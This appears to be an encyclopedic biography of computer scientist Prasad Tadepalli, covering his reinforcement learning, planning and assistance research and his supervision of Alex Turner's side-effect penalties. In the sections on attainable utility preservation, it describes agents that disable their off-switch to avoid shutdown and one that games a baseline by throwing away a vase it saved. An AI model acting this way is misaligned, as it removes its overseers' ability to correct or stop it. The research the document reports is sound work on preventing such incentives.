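# Prasad Tadepalli: Career, Machine Learning Research and Work on AI Safety

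## Education, career at Oregon State and public statements on AI

Prasad Tadepalli is a professor of computer science at Oregon State University in Corvallis, where he has taught since 1989 and now directs the graduate program in artificial intelligence. He studies machine learning, particularly how programs can learn to plan and act. People who read about AI safety mostly know him for a few papers he wrote with his doctoral student Alex Turner and others. These papers cover how to keep an AI agent from disturbing its surroundings while it does its job, and why agents with very different goals might all tend to seek power. The CSAuthors bibliography *Prasad Tadepalli* lists at least 148 papers from 1987 to 2025, and six of them, all from 2019 to 2022, belong to this line of research.

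### Reinforcement learning in brief

The safety papers and much of Tadepalli's earlier work are based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function, which defines the agent's task by assigning a number to each state or action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

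For example, a cleaning robot might have a battery that is either charged or low. In both states it can clean, for a reward of 1, or recharge, for a reward of 0. If it cleans while charged, the battery has a 50% chance of being low at the next step. If it cleans while low, it receives the reward of 1, then goes dead and earns nothing more. Recharging always leaves the battery charged.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Two candidates here are "always clean" and "clean when charged, recharge when low". Which one is better depends on the discount rate, written γ, a factor between 0 and 1 by which a reward counts for less with each step it lies in the future. The agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on:

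r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the battery is low. Under "always clean", the robot can expect a reward of exactly 1, from one last round of cleaning. Let V be the value of starting with a charged battery under the other policy. Recharging takes a step, so the low state is worth γV, and V = 1 + γ(½V + ½γV), which gives V = 1/(1 − ½γ − ½γ²). With γ = 0.9, V is about 6.9 and the low state is worth about 6.2, so the robot should recharge. With γ = 0.5, V is 1.6 and the low state is worth only 0.8, so the robot should keep cleaning until the battery runs out. The better choice changes at a γ of about 0.56. Researchers call the policy that earns the most reward possible the optimal policy, and in this example changing the discount rate alone can change which policy is optimal.

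Anyone who knows all the probabilities can calculate the optimal policy, which is called planning. A reinforcement learning agent starts without these probabilities and has to try actions and see what follows. Two features of the robot matter for the safety research. Its reward function counts only cleaning, so it loses no reward if it breaks a vase. And when γ is high, it keeps itself running, although recharging earns no reward in itself.

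### From Warangal to Rutgers

Tadepalli grew up in a small village in India, where the whole elementary school sat in one room. According to his faculty profile, Oregon State University's *Prasad Tadepalli*, he earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the Regional Engineering College in Warangal in 1979 and a master's in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, in 1981. In Oregon State University's *Prasad Tadepalli Profile*, published in March 2018, he recalled that it was a revelation when, as a graduate student in India, he first encountered the idea of using computers to understand the human mind. He then came to the United States as a software engineer on assignment in New York, but soon wanted more intellectual stimulation and turned to research.

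He explained his motives more fully in a long interview, Oregon State University's *Applying AI to Real World Problems*. He was drawn to AI partly by Alan Turing's philosophical question of how to tell whether something thinks, which Turing proposed to settle by putting questions to a black box and judging the answers. Tadepalli also liked chess and puzzles, and wondered how to make a computer play them and, later, learn to play them. He still plays several correspondence games at a time.

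He received his doctorate in computer science from Rutgers University in New Jersey in 1990. In the interview he names Tom Mitchell, one of the early leaders of machine learning, as his advisor, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Prasad Tadepalli*, lists only Mitchell. The entry gives no dissertation title, but the subject was fairly clearly explanation-based learning, the topic of the papers Tadepalli published around that time. Mitchell was helping to shape this approach at Rutgers, and *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) sets out a unifying view of it.

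The method lets a program learn a general rule from a single example if it already has considerable knowledge of the subject. In a standard illustration, a program is given the rules that a cup is anything stable, liftable and open at the top, and that a light object with a handle is liftable. When it is shown a red mug, it can prove from such rules that the mug is a cup. The proof uses the mug's handle and flat base but not its colour, so the program keeps those features in its general rule and leaves out the colour. A program that learned only from statistical regularities would need many mugs of different colours to learn the same rule.

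However, the program must be able to finish the proof. In chess, the rules determine in principle whether a position is won, but working through every line of play takes far too long. Tadepalli worked on this problem in the years around his doctorate. His papers on it include *On the Tractability of Learning from Incomplete Theories* (1988) and *Lazy Explanation-Based Learning: A Solution to the Intractable Theory Problem* (1989). He applied the lazy version to chess endgames.

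It is less clear how Mitchell supervised the thesis, because he seems to have left Rutgers before Tadepalli finished. Mitchell was still there in August 1985, when he and his co-authors submitted their paper on explanation-based generalization. By 1990 his student Oren Etzioni was finishing at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, according to *Tom Michael Mitchell* on Neurotree, an academic family tree. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Tom Michael Mitchell* lists more of his students with Carnegie Mellon doctorates in 1991 and 1992, and two with Rutgers doctorates in 1990: Tadepalli and Sridhar Mahadevan, who also went on to work on reinforcement learning. Mitchell most likely moved in the late 1980s and supervised his remaining Rutgers students from Pittsburgh. Tadepalli took up his post in Oregon in 1989, so in the last year of the doctorate he was probably working with an advisor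 in Pennsylvania toward a degree from a university in New Jersey.

### Oregon State

Tadepalli went to Oregon State because of Thomas Dietterich, whom he credits with founding AI there. Dietterich was a friend of Mitchell's, and Tadepalli had read his papers and begun attending talks. The university had only two people in AI when Tadepalli arrived as an assistant professor. He was not sure at first that he would stay, and says he did mostly because of his colleagues and the collaborations he could build with them.

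The group grew about a decade later. *6 Things You Might Not Know About OSU and AI*, a feature in the alumni magazine (Hautala, McFarland and colleagues, 2025), traces the growth to a decision in about 2001, when the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering, under Terri Fiez, made hiring AI faculty one of its top priorities. Fiez told the magazine that this helped the department keep Dietterich and Tadepalli and attract new people. Alan Fern, one of the early hires, became a frequent co-author of Tadepalli's. The magazine had reason to flatter the university, but Fern's remark that the decision came "well before AI was a hot topic" fits the dates.

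Tadepalli is also an action editor for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and *Machine Learning*, handling submissions and their reviews. In 2007 he co-chaired the international conference on inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn rules written in formal logic. According to his Rutgers University alumni page, he has also been an area chair and senior program committee member for two large conferences, ICML and AAAI, and has had an editorial role at the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning*. In 2007 he gave a conference tutorial on reinforcement learning with Vivek Borkar and Mahadevan, his contemporary under Mitchell.

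His Oregon State University homepage, *Prasad Tadepalli*, lists fifteen former doctoral students and their topics. Ray Liere worked on classifying texts with as few labelled examples as possible, Neville Mehta on how an agent can discover the subtasks of a larger task, Scott Proper on reinforcement learning with several agents, and Walker Orr on getting programs to follow a narrative. Turner is the only one listed under "AI Safety". Tadepalli does not list safety among his own research interests, which are natural language understanding, reinforcement learning, relational learning and causal inference on the homepage, and reinforcement learning, explainable AI, automated planning and machine learning on his faculty profile. This suggests that safety entered his group as one student's subject, alongside a well-established research program.

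The graduate program that he directs opened in the autumn of 2021. Hautala and colleagues describe it as the first in the United States to offer both master's and doctoral degrees in AI. Until then, students who wanted to specialise in AI took a degree in computer science or electrical engineering. This was awkward for those from other fields, such as a physics graduate who had taught himself to program but faced remedial courses. The new program requires four courses in AI and lets students count relevant work in other disciplines, such as biology for those interested in computational biology. Three classes are compulsory: a broad introduction called Big Ideas in AI, a class on algorithms, and one on social and ethical issues in AI. Master's students do team projects in a capstone class, which replaced one-to-one project advising. Companies offered about 33 projects for it, far more than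 the class could take on.

In the Oregon State University interview, Tadepalli said the program's interdisciplinary character was "still kind of ambition more than a reality". Five more faculty members had joined, but most came from his own school, Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. He is still a professor there and the program's director. According to his university profile, he is not accepting new students.

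### What he has said about AI

The same interview contains his main public remarks on the dangers of AI. It is undated, but he talks about the graduate program as already under way, which places it around the autumn of 2021 or later. The university was publicising a new degree, and most of the questions were about the program and the state of the field, which affects how much weight the remarks can bear.

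In the interview, he took a generally practical and hopeful view of AI. He called it the "outward-looking face of computer science", the part that applies efficient algorithms to problems in oceanography, engineering or the climate. He thought AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, could help to make drug design less a matter of trial and error and more like aircraft design. He also described his own group's project on grapes. Vines build up resistance to cold over the winter, and a grower who can predict how resistant they are on a given night knows when to heat the vineyard to save the crop.

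When asked about the biggest challenges in the field, Tadepalli named the opacity of neural networks, and he discussed it for longer than any other risk. A person cannot check why a network refused someone credit or advised against a prisoner's release, because the only account of its decision is a huge collection of numerical weights. He contrasted this with a doctor, whose explanation another doctor can follow even if the patient does not. Computers, he said, were "far away from that level". He thought a black box unacceptable for life-or-death decisions. His own work on explainable AI tries to provide some of the missing explanations, for instance by finding which parts of a picture led a program to call it a bird, or which objects led it to classify a room as a kitchen and not an office. These explanations are for people, whereas in his doctoral field the program built a proof for its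 own use in learning.

Tadepalli raised AI safety himself at the end of the interview, when asked whether he had anything to add. He said he was "passionate about" it and described the potential abuse of AI, including surveillance, disinformation, and a future in which anybody could create fake videos. He gave these as his reasons for teaching students the ethical and social side of AI. Asked about watchdogs, he pointed to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and to conferences that now dealt specifically with safety. He said awareness had grown a great deal in a few years and that he was optimistic.

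All the dangers in that answer come from people misusing AI. Tadepalli does not mention power-seeking or loss of control, the possibility that an AI system pursues its own goals in ways that people can no longer stop. He co-authored work on this subject at about the same time, but the omission is weak evidence of his views, since nobody asked him about it and he was making only a few closing remarks to prospective students and employers. The interview also gives no evidence that he shares the more alarming conclusions some readers have drawn from the papers. His remarks on explanation are closer to technical safety, since a system that nobody can inspect may cause unintended harm.

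Dietterich has been the more public of the two on these questions. He was president of the AAAI when Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about the dangers of AI in the mid-2010s, and Oregon State University reported that he had been giving the academic perspective in articles, on video and on radio. His later research includes ways to make AI systems more reliable in high-risk decisions, such as those self-driving cars make.

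## Research on learning, planning and assistance with Dietterich and Fern

After his doctorate, Tadepalli kept working on problems too large for a program to reason through in full. In *Learning to Solve Problems from Exercises* (2008), he studied one approach, in which programs start with simple practice problems and use what they learn to solve harder ones. By then, much of his work was in reinforcement learning, where he, his students and Dietterich mostly took the agent's reward function as given and looked for ways to learn faster. With Fern, he also studied what a program should do when only a person knows the goal.

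### Average reward and H-learning

In average-reward reinforcement learning, the goal is the highest average reward per step over an unlimited run, with no discount on later rewards. Discounting makes sense when later rewards are worth less, but for a machine that repeats the same job indefinitely, such as a delivery truck, there is often no reason to value today's deliveries above next week's.

Suppose an agent can choose between two loops. One pays 1 at every step. The other pays 10 at every fifth step and nothing in between, so it averages 2 per step. At a discount rate of 0.5, the first loop is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. In the second, the agent waits four steps before the step that pays, and each later payment comes five steps after the last, so the loop is worth

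10 × 0.5⁴ / (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.65

The discounting agent therefore chooses the loop that earns half as much. It would choose correctly at any γ above about 0.74, but this threshold rises toward 1 as the cycle gets longer, and a γ very close to 1 tends to make learning slow. Mahadevan (1996) likewise argued in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the undiscounted approach suits cyclical tasks better, although researchers had studied it much less.

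Tadepalli and his doctoral student DoKyeong Ok developed H-learning, an average-reward method. Ok's *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Automatic Guided Vehicle Scheduling* describes it as an undiscounted version of adaptive real-time dynamic programming and traces it to a 1989 algorithm by Jalali and Ferguson. H-learning is model-based, which means that the agent uses its experience to estimate the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and the reward for taking that action there, and then plans with these estimates. Q-learning, the best-known alternative, does not use such a model.

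H-learning works with two quantities. The gain, ρ, is the average reward per step. The bias of a state, h(s), measures how much more the agent collects in the long run by starting there than the average alone would predict. Under an optimal policy they satisfy

h(s) = maxᵤ [ r(s, u) + Σ p(s′|s, u) h(s′) ] − ρ

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In the five-step loop, ρ is 2. The bias rises by 2 with each step toward the payment and drops by 8 when the agent collects it.

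The agent does not know ρ at the start, so it corrects its estimate as it goes:

ρ ← (1 − α)ρ + α[ r(s, a) − h(s) + h(s′) ]

Here a is the action the agent took, s′ is the state it reached, and α is a small learning rate. Once the biases in the loop are right, the bracket equals 0 + 2 on a step without a reward and 10 − 8 on a step with one. Both equal the true average of 2, because the biases spread each reward over the steps that led to it. The agent makes this correction only after taking the action that currently looks best, since exploratory moves would distort the estimate. It also keeps adjusting h(s) to bring the two sides of the first equation closer together.

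In *Model-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Tadepalli and Ok (1998) found that H-learning converged faster and more reliably than its discounted counterpart at scheduling a simulated factory vehicle. In *Auto-Exploratory Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Ok and Tadepalli (1996) had introduced a version that explores unfamiliar states even though it always takes the action that looks best. This version outperformed the original H-learning combined with several standard exploration methods, including random moves.

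In *Scaling Model-Based Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Product Delivery*, Proper and Tadepalli (2006) tried a much larger problem than these earlier ones, in which four trucks supply five shops from a depot. Each move carries a fuel penalty of 0.1, and each customer who finds an empty shelf adds a penalty of 5. The trucks' positions and loads and the shops' stock levels combine into about 19.5 billion states, and the trucks have 6,561 joint actions at each step. Customers buy at random, so a single action can have many outcomes.

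Proper and Tadepalli dealt with each difficulty separately. They replaced the table of 19.5 billion state values with a sum over truck–shop pairs, which they said needs only about 5,000 numbers. To choose a joint action, their program improved one truck's action at a time until no single change helped, so it examined about 44 combinations on average, compared with about 385 for a full search. They also changed H-learning to value the situation after the trucks act but before the customers do, so the program no longer had to consider every possible pattern of shopping.

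The faster search and the changed algorithm together cut a training run from 148 seconds to 15. The new algorithm also earned a better average reward than both ordinary H-learning and a fairly sophisticated hand-written delivery program. The test was a simulation with invented costs, but it showed that the method could handle a problem far too big for a plain table.

### Discovering subtasks with Dietterich

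The delivery program still had to learn its whole job from scratch. A person who has learned to drive to one address can use most of that skill to drive to another, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) introduced a way for reinforcement learning to reuse skills like this. MAXQ splits a large Markov decision process into a hierarchy of smaller ones and adds their values together, but somebody had to design the hierarchy by hand.

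*Automatic Discovery and Transfer of MAXQ Hierarchies* (2008), by Mehta, Ray, Tadepalli and Dietterich, automated this step. Its algorithm, HI-MAT, needs one successful solution to a small version of the task and a model of which features of the world each action depends on and which it changes.

They illustrate it with a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid that must collect a passenger and take them to a destination. Suppose the taxi succeeds by moving north and east, picking up the passenger, moving west and south, and putting the passenger down. HI-MAT links each action to the later actions that depend on its effects, then works backward from the goal. Putting the passenger down achieves the goal only if the passenger is in the taxi and the taxi is at the destination. The moves west and south brought the taxi to the destination, so they form one subtask. The moves north and east and the pickup got the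 passenger into the taxi, so they form another, which the algorithm splits into driving and picking up. It then generalises, so a driving subtask that used only north and east in the example may also use south and west.

Each subtask keeps only the features that matter to it. When driving to the destination, for example, the agent can ignore where the passenger started. This recalls the explanation-based learning Tadepalli worked on as a doctoral student, and Mehta and colleagues compare their method to his earlier work with Dietterich on explanation-based reinforcement learning. They call a hierarchy "safe" if no subtask ignores a feature that affects its reward. Mehta and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the action models, the largest value table in their hierarchy is no bigger than the largest in any other safe hierarchy that fits the example.

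In the taxi world, with the walls rearranged, an agent using the discovered hierarchy learned about as fast as one using a hierarchy designed by hand. Copying the old task's values as well slowed learning, because the agent had to unlearn them. The other main test was gathering gold and wood in the strategy game Wargus. HI-MAT learned a hierarchy from a map with one worker, then applied it to a map with four times the area, three workers and three times the quotas. On the larger map, this hierarchy beat the hand-designed one because the solved example had given it stricter conditions for ending each subtask.

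HI-MAT also did far better than VISA, an earlier automatic method, on a bit-flipping puzzle, but the authors had designed the puzzle to show the value of a solved example. Its main limitation is that it must be given accurate models of the actions, which a reinforcement learning agent normally lacks at the start.

### Helping a user whose goal is hidden

In all this work the program knows its task or at least receives rewards that define it, but an assistant often has neither. Tadepalli had worked on a related problem early in his career, when he, Mitchell, Mahadevan and others wrote about "learning apprentices", which watch a person work and learn to do the same. But helping someone usually means doing something other than copying them. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007) treated helping as a separate problem, in which the assistant must work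 out what the user is trying to do and choose actions that reduce the user's total effort. Fern and colleagues (2014) developed the theory and experiments in a long journal article with the same title.

Their model is a "hidden-goal" Markov decision process. The user picks a goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook. The assistant can see the state of the kitchen and everything the user does, but not the goal. The user and assistant take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. All rewards are defined from the user's point of view.

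The assistant keeps a probability for each goal. After the user takes action a in state s, it updates the probability of goal g in proportion to

P(g) × π(a|s, g)

where π(a|s, g) is the chance that a user with goal g would take that action. For example, suppose a user is equally likely to want wood or gold, and steps east 80% of the time when after gold but only 20% of the time when after wood. One step east raises the probability of gold from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. The assistant does not know the user's habits at first, so it starts by assuming that the user mostly makes good choices and adjusts as it watches.

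Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best possible assistant is, in general, PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. They therefore also studied a simpler case, where the assistant offers help with one action at a time, a wrong offer does no harm, and the user always accepts a useful one. In this case, it works well for the assistant to eliminate the goals that the user's behaviour has contradicted and offer the action most likely to suit the user's goal, given those that remain.

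In the proof, each rejected offer lets the assistant eliminate at least half of the remaining probability. If the assistant initially treats 64 goals as equally likely, it can make at most six wrong offers, because halving 64 six times leaves one. In general, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals.

The team tested two versions of the assistant on 12 computer science graduate students at Oregon State. In the first game, players crossed a grid to fetch an item and had to open a door at every square, while the assistant tried to open the right door for them. It saved them 51% to 55% of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the second game, players cooked one of eight recipes. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but the researchers did not let it pour anything into the bowl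 because pouring was irreversible. It saved players 54% to 64% of their actions.

They also applied the model to a tool Dietterich had helped develop, which suggests folders when someone opens or saves a file. On records of 810 requests, their version reduced the average number of clicks from 1.37 to 1.23, compared with 2.6 for the Windows default. This result is less convincing than those from the games, because they simulated the user and assumed near-perfect choices. In all three settings, the assistant had a complete list of possible goals, which a real assistant would rarely have.

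The model also makes the important assumption that the user pays no attention to the assistant's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They proposed a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In their game, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the human has a reason to teach. For example, a person showing a robot how to make coffee might do better to slow down and point out where the spare beans are than to make it as efficiently as possible.

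Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the 2014 article and call its hidden-goal model a special case of their own. The main difference, they write, is that Fern's team treated the human as part of the environment, whereas they treat the human as a second decision-maker. The citation shows that they recognised the assistance model as a predecessor, but not that they got their idea from it. Two of them later worked with Tadepalli, Stuart Russell on a 2021 paper about learning causal structure and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the first paper about side effects.

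### Learning from comparisons

A program can learn a goal by watching a person only if the person can do the task. Few people can control every joint of a robot, but many can tell which of two attempts looks better. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) developed a method that learns from such judgments without ever seeing a reward. The program shows an expert two short runs, or trajectories, that start from the same state, and the expert picks the one closer to the desired behaviour.

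The method assumes that the expert has some target policy in mind, written θ. For any candidate θ, the program can calculate d, the expected distance between a run and what that policy would have done from the same starting point. The probability that the expert prefers run 1 to run 2 is then

Φ( [ d(run 2, θ) − d(run 1, θ) ] / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how noisy the expert's answers are. If both runs are equally close to the target, the probability is 50%. If run 1 is closer by one unit and σ is 1, it is 84%. Each answer therefore makes some candidate policies more plausible and others less so, and the program ends up with the most plausible one it has found.

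An expert's time is limited, so Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which questions to ask. In one, the program draws two policies that both fit the answers so far and looks for a starting state from which they behave very differently. In the other, it considers several possible questions and asks the one whose answer should change its estimate of the right policy most. The second method took about ten times as much computing but usually learned slightly faster.

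They tested the method on four standard control problems, including balancing a bicycle and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and it learned the target behaviour in all of them. With the car, 50 questions chosen for their effect on beliefs did as well as more than 500 random ones. On the bicycle and on a swinging two-link robot, careful selection helped little, because random questions already worked well. The "expert" in every experiment was a program that used a good policy to answer questions, with some noise, so the results provide little evidence about whether real people could give answers good enough to learn from.

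In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues answered that question by having human contractors compare video clips one or two seconds long. A neural network learned a reward function from the contractors' choices while an agent trained on the rewards the network predicted. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for the agent to learn most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks the researchers tried, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. AI companies later used the same general approach to train chatbots.

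The 2012 paper by Tadepalli and his colleagues helped to shape how the 2017 system collected human feedback, but not how it learned from that feedback. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" the paper, although their clips usually start from different states. They credit Riad Akrour and his co-authors for the overall approach of learning from preferences, and cite Wilson's team among about ten earlier groups that worked on human ratings or rankings. They also doubted whether the 2012 method would work on complex tasks or with real people. It inferred a target policy from features that the researchers chose by hand, whereas the 2017 system learned a reward function from raw observations.

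### Structured prediction, explanation and planning

Fern and Tadepalli also worked on structured prediction, in which a program must produce several linked answers at once, such as all the letters of a handwritten word. Doppa, Fern and Tadepalli's HC-Search (2013) divides the job between two learned functions. A heuristic guides the search toward promising candidates, and a cost function chooses the best candidate found. This makes mistakes easier to diagnose, because either the search missed the right answer or the program found it and chose another.

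A common way to explain an image classifier's result is a heat map showing which parts of the picture mattered to it. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2021), Vivswan Shitole, Fuxin Li, Minsuk Kahng, Tadepalli and Fern argued that a single map can mislead, because several combinations of regions may each be enough for the same classification. A network might recognise a bird from its beak and wing, or equally well from its head and tail. Their "structured attention graphs" show several such combinations together and how the network's confidence falls as parts of them are removed.

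Tadepalli's more recent work with Fern returns to problems that have a known goal but are hard because of their size. *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning* (Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on small planning problems that ordinary planning programs solve easily, and then used on problems too large for those programs. A first version of the paper appeared in December 2024.

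Many earlier systems learn a value for every state, such as its distance from the goal, and these values have to be consistent across the whole problem. The new network only ranks the actions available in the current state. It represents a problem as a graph that includes the possible actions, which lets it handle problems with any number of objects. On standard planning benchmarks, it solved more problems and found better plans than the systems it was compared with, including others that rank actions.

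## Supervising Alex Turner and the experiments on side effects

The research on assistance concerned programs that work out what a person wants. Alex Turner brought Tadepalli the related problem of how an agent can avoid doing damage when its designers give it an incomplete or mistaken goal.

Turner began his doctorate at Oregon State in the autumn of 2016, with Fern as his first advisor. In 2018 he wanted to take a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He later wrote that he would rather have been expelled than miss it, and that this thought gave him the courage to find a new advisor, Tadepalli, who would let him work on AI safety, whatever happened to his funding.

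In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner thanked Tadepalli for patient advice and for the "trust to pursue my own research directions", even before it was clear that they made sense. He also thanked Fern for his understanding and support during a "rocky first year". Both Fern and Dietterich commented on the first paper about side effects. The paper's method was Turner's own idea, which he had already described online. Tadepalli's main contribution at the start seems to have been giving Turner room to develop it.

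Turner named his university, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Long-Term Future Fund as his funders. The last three support work on risks to humanity's future, among other causes. Tadepalli's own grants during this work came from more conventional funders, the National Science Foundation and DARPA (the US military's research agency).

In the introduction to his thesis, Turner estimated that unless the field changes course, there is about a 70% chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years. He presented this as his personal opinion and did not make the full case for it. Tadepalli's supervision of the thesis does not imply that he shares the estimate.

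### How attainable utility preservation works

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. To penalise each harmful side effect, designers would have to think of them all in advance. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant to avoid this by penalising the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start with the ordinary reward function R and add a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most discounted reward it could collect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. It makes the same calculation for doing nothing, written ∅. The reward it actually works for is

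R(s, a) − λ × [ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

The numerator adds up the changes in what the agent could attain. The denominator scales that total relative to what the agent could attain anyway, and λ sets how heavily the changes count.

Suppose a robot's shortest route pushes a crate into a corner, and the robot can never get it out. The designers reward the robot only for reaching its destination. If the robot did nothing at this step, it could earn 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals. After pushing the crate, it could earn 4, 9 and 5. The changes are 6, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, or a third of the original total of 24. Multiplying that third by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.22, which is subtracted from the robot's reward for the push.

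Now suppose the path around the crate is two steps longer. With a discount rate of 0.996, arriving two steps later lowers a reward of 1 by less than 0.01. The extra steps bring only small penalties, since the robot can easily reverse them. The robot therefore goes around the crate, although nobody has told it that crates matter.

In the experiments, the auxiliary goals gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. A state includes the crate's position, so a crate stuck in a corner puts many states out of reach and lowers the reward the agent could earn under most of these goals. The researchers hope that the same kinds of damage usually also hinder the designers' true goal, which the agent does not know.

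AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. If it compared with the starting state instead, it would penalise changes that happen anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compared with a world where the agent had never acted, a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from disposal could collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because this would bring the world back to what it would have been.

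The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that lets people shut it down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling the switch.

### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five gridworlds, simple simulated grids where the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. In "Options", the short route wedges a crate in a corner. In "Damage", the agent may bump into a person pacing back and forth. In "Correction", the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch.

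The other two check whether a penalty creates bad incentives of its own. In "Offset", the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back. In "Interference", it should let a moving pallet reach a person. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 from its score for the side effect, a deduction the agent did not observe. In "Correction", the best outcome was for the agent to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

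They compared AUP with standard Q-learning and with relative reachability, a method by Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. They also tested four altered versions of AUP.

| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
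| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard Q-learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version without planning failed Correction because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At a discount rate of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. But an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on its next move, so waiting seems to lose almost none of that value, and the penalty for disabling the switch at once is only 1. The planning version avoids this by comparing "act, then do nothing for several steps" with "do nothing throughout". The agent stays on in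 the first case and is off in the second, so the penalty is large.

The full method's advantage over relative reachability is smaller than its perfect score in the table suggests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it made the same comparison with inaction and also penalised gains. It was more surprising that random goals worked at all. Turner and colleagues used 30 by default, but five were enough in Options, which suggests that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is closely tied to its ability to achieve others.

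The planning agents also had perfect models of their tiny worlds. The comparison with inaction has problems that did not appear in any of the five tests. In a 2021 interview with Turner on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Daniel Filan raised an example from Krakovna's later work. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Because doing nothing at this point leads to a broken vase, AUP counts closing the door as a change and penalises it. Turner said he did not know of a clean solution, and added that some environments offer no way of doing nothing.

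### SafeLife

The next study moved from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley had introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), where their ordinary reinforcement learning agents performed well on tasks but caused large side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so one small disturbance can spread a long way.

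In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used green cell patterns to represent what an agent should leave alone. The task reward did not depend on these patterns. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have looked if the agent had touched nothing. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the side-effect score.

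Random rewards for billions of states would be far too hard to learn, so the team used a single learned auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, collecting images of the game. A neural network learned to compress each image into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then trained for a million steps to earn this reward, and for another 3.9 million on the real task with an AUP penalty that gradually increased.

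The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty. In three of the four tasks, agents built grey patterns in marked areas, and in the fourth they removed red cells.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Building, with more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
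| Building, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same as PPO's |

The team also tested three other agents. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning without a penalty, eventually earned more reward than AUP on the easy building task but did extremely badly when yellow cells appeared. A "naive" agent, which lost reward for any difference from the starting state, often caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less. With the yellow cells it usually earned nothing, because the world kept changing around it. The last agent used AUP with a cruder auxiliary goal, a random combination of image values, and cut side effects by 48% in the yellow-cell task but only slightly elsewhere.

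These are good results for a method that receives no information about green cells, but they vary a lot. In a separate series of runs on the easy building task, the default version of AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects, a much smaller reduction than in the table. Turner and colleagues had tuned the settings on this task.

They could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked well while four or eight worked poorly, even though more goals had helped in the gridworlds. If the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the levels used for training, but in other runs AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO when every level was new. AUP also does not prevent serious mistakes while the agent is still learning.

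### A game in which the goal comes later

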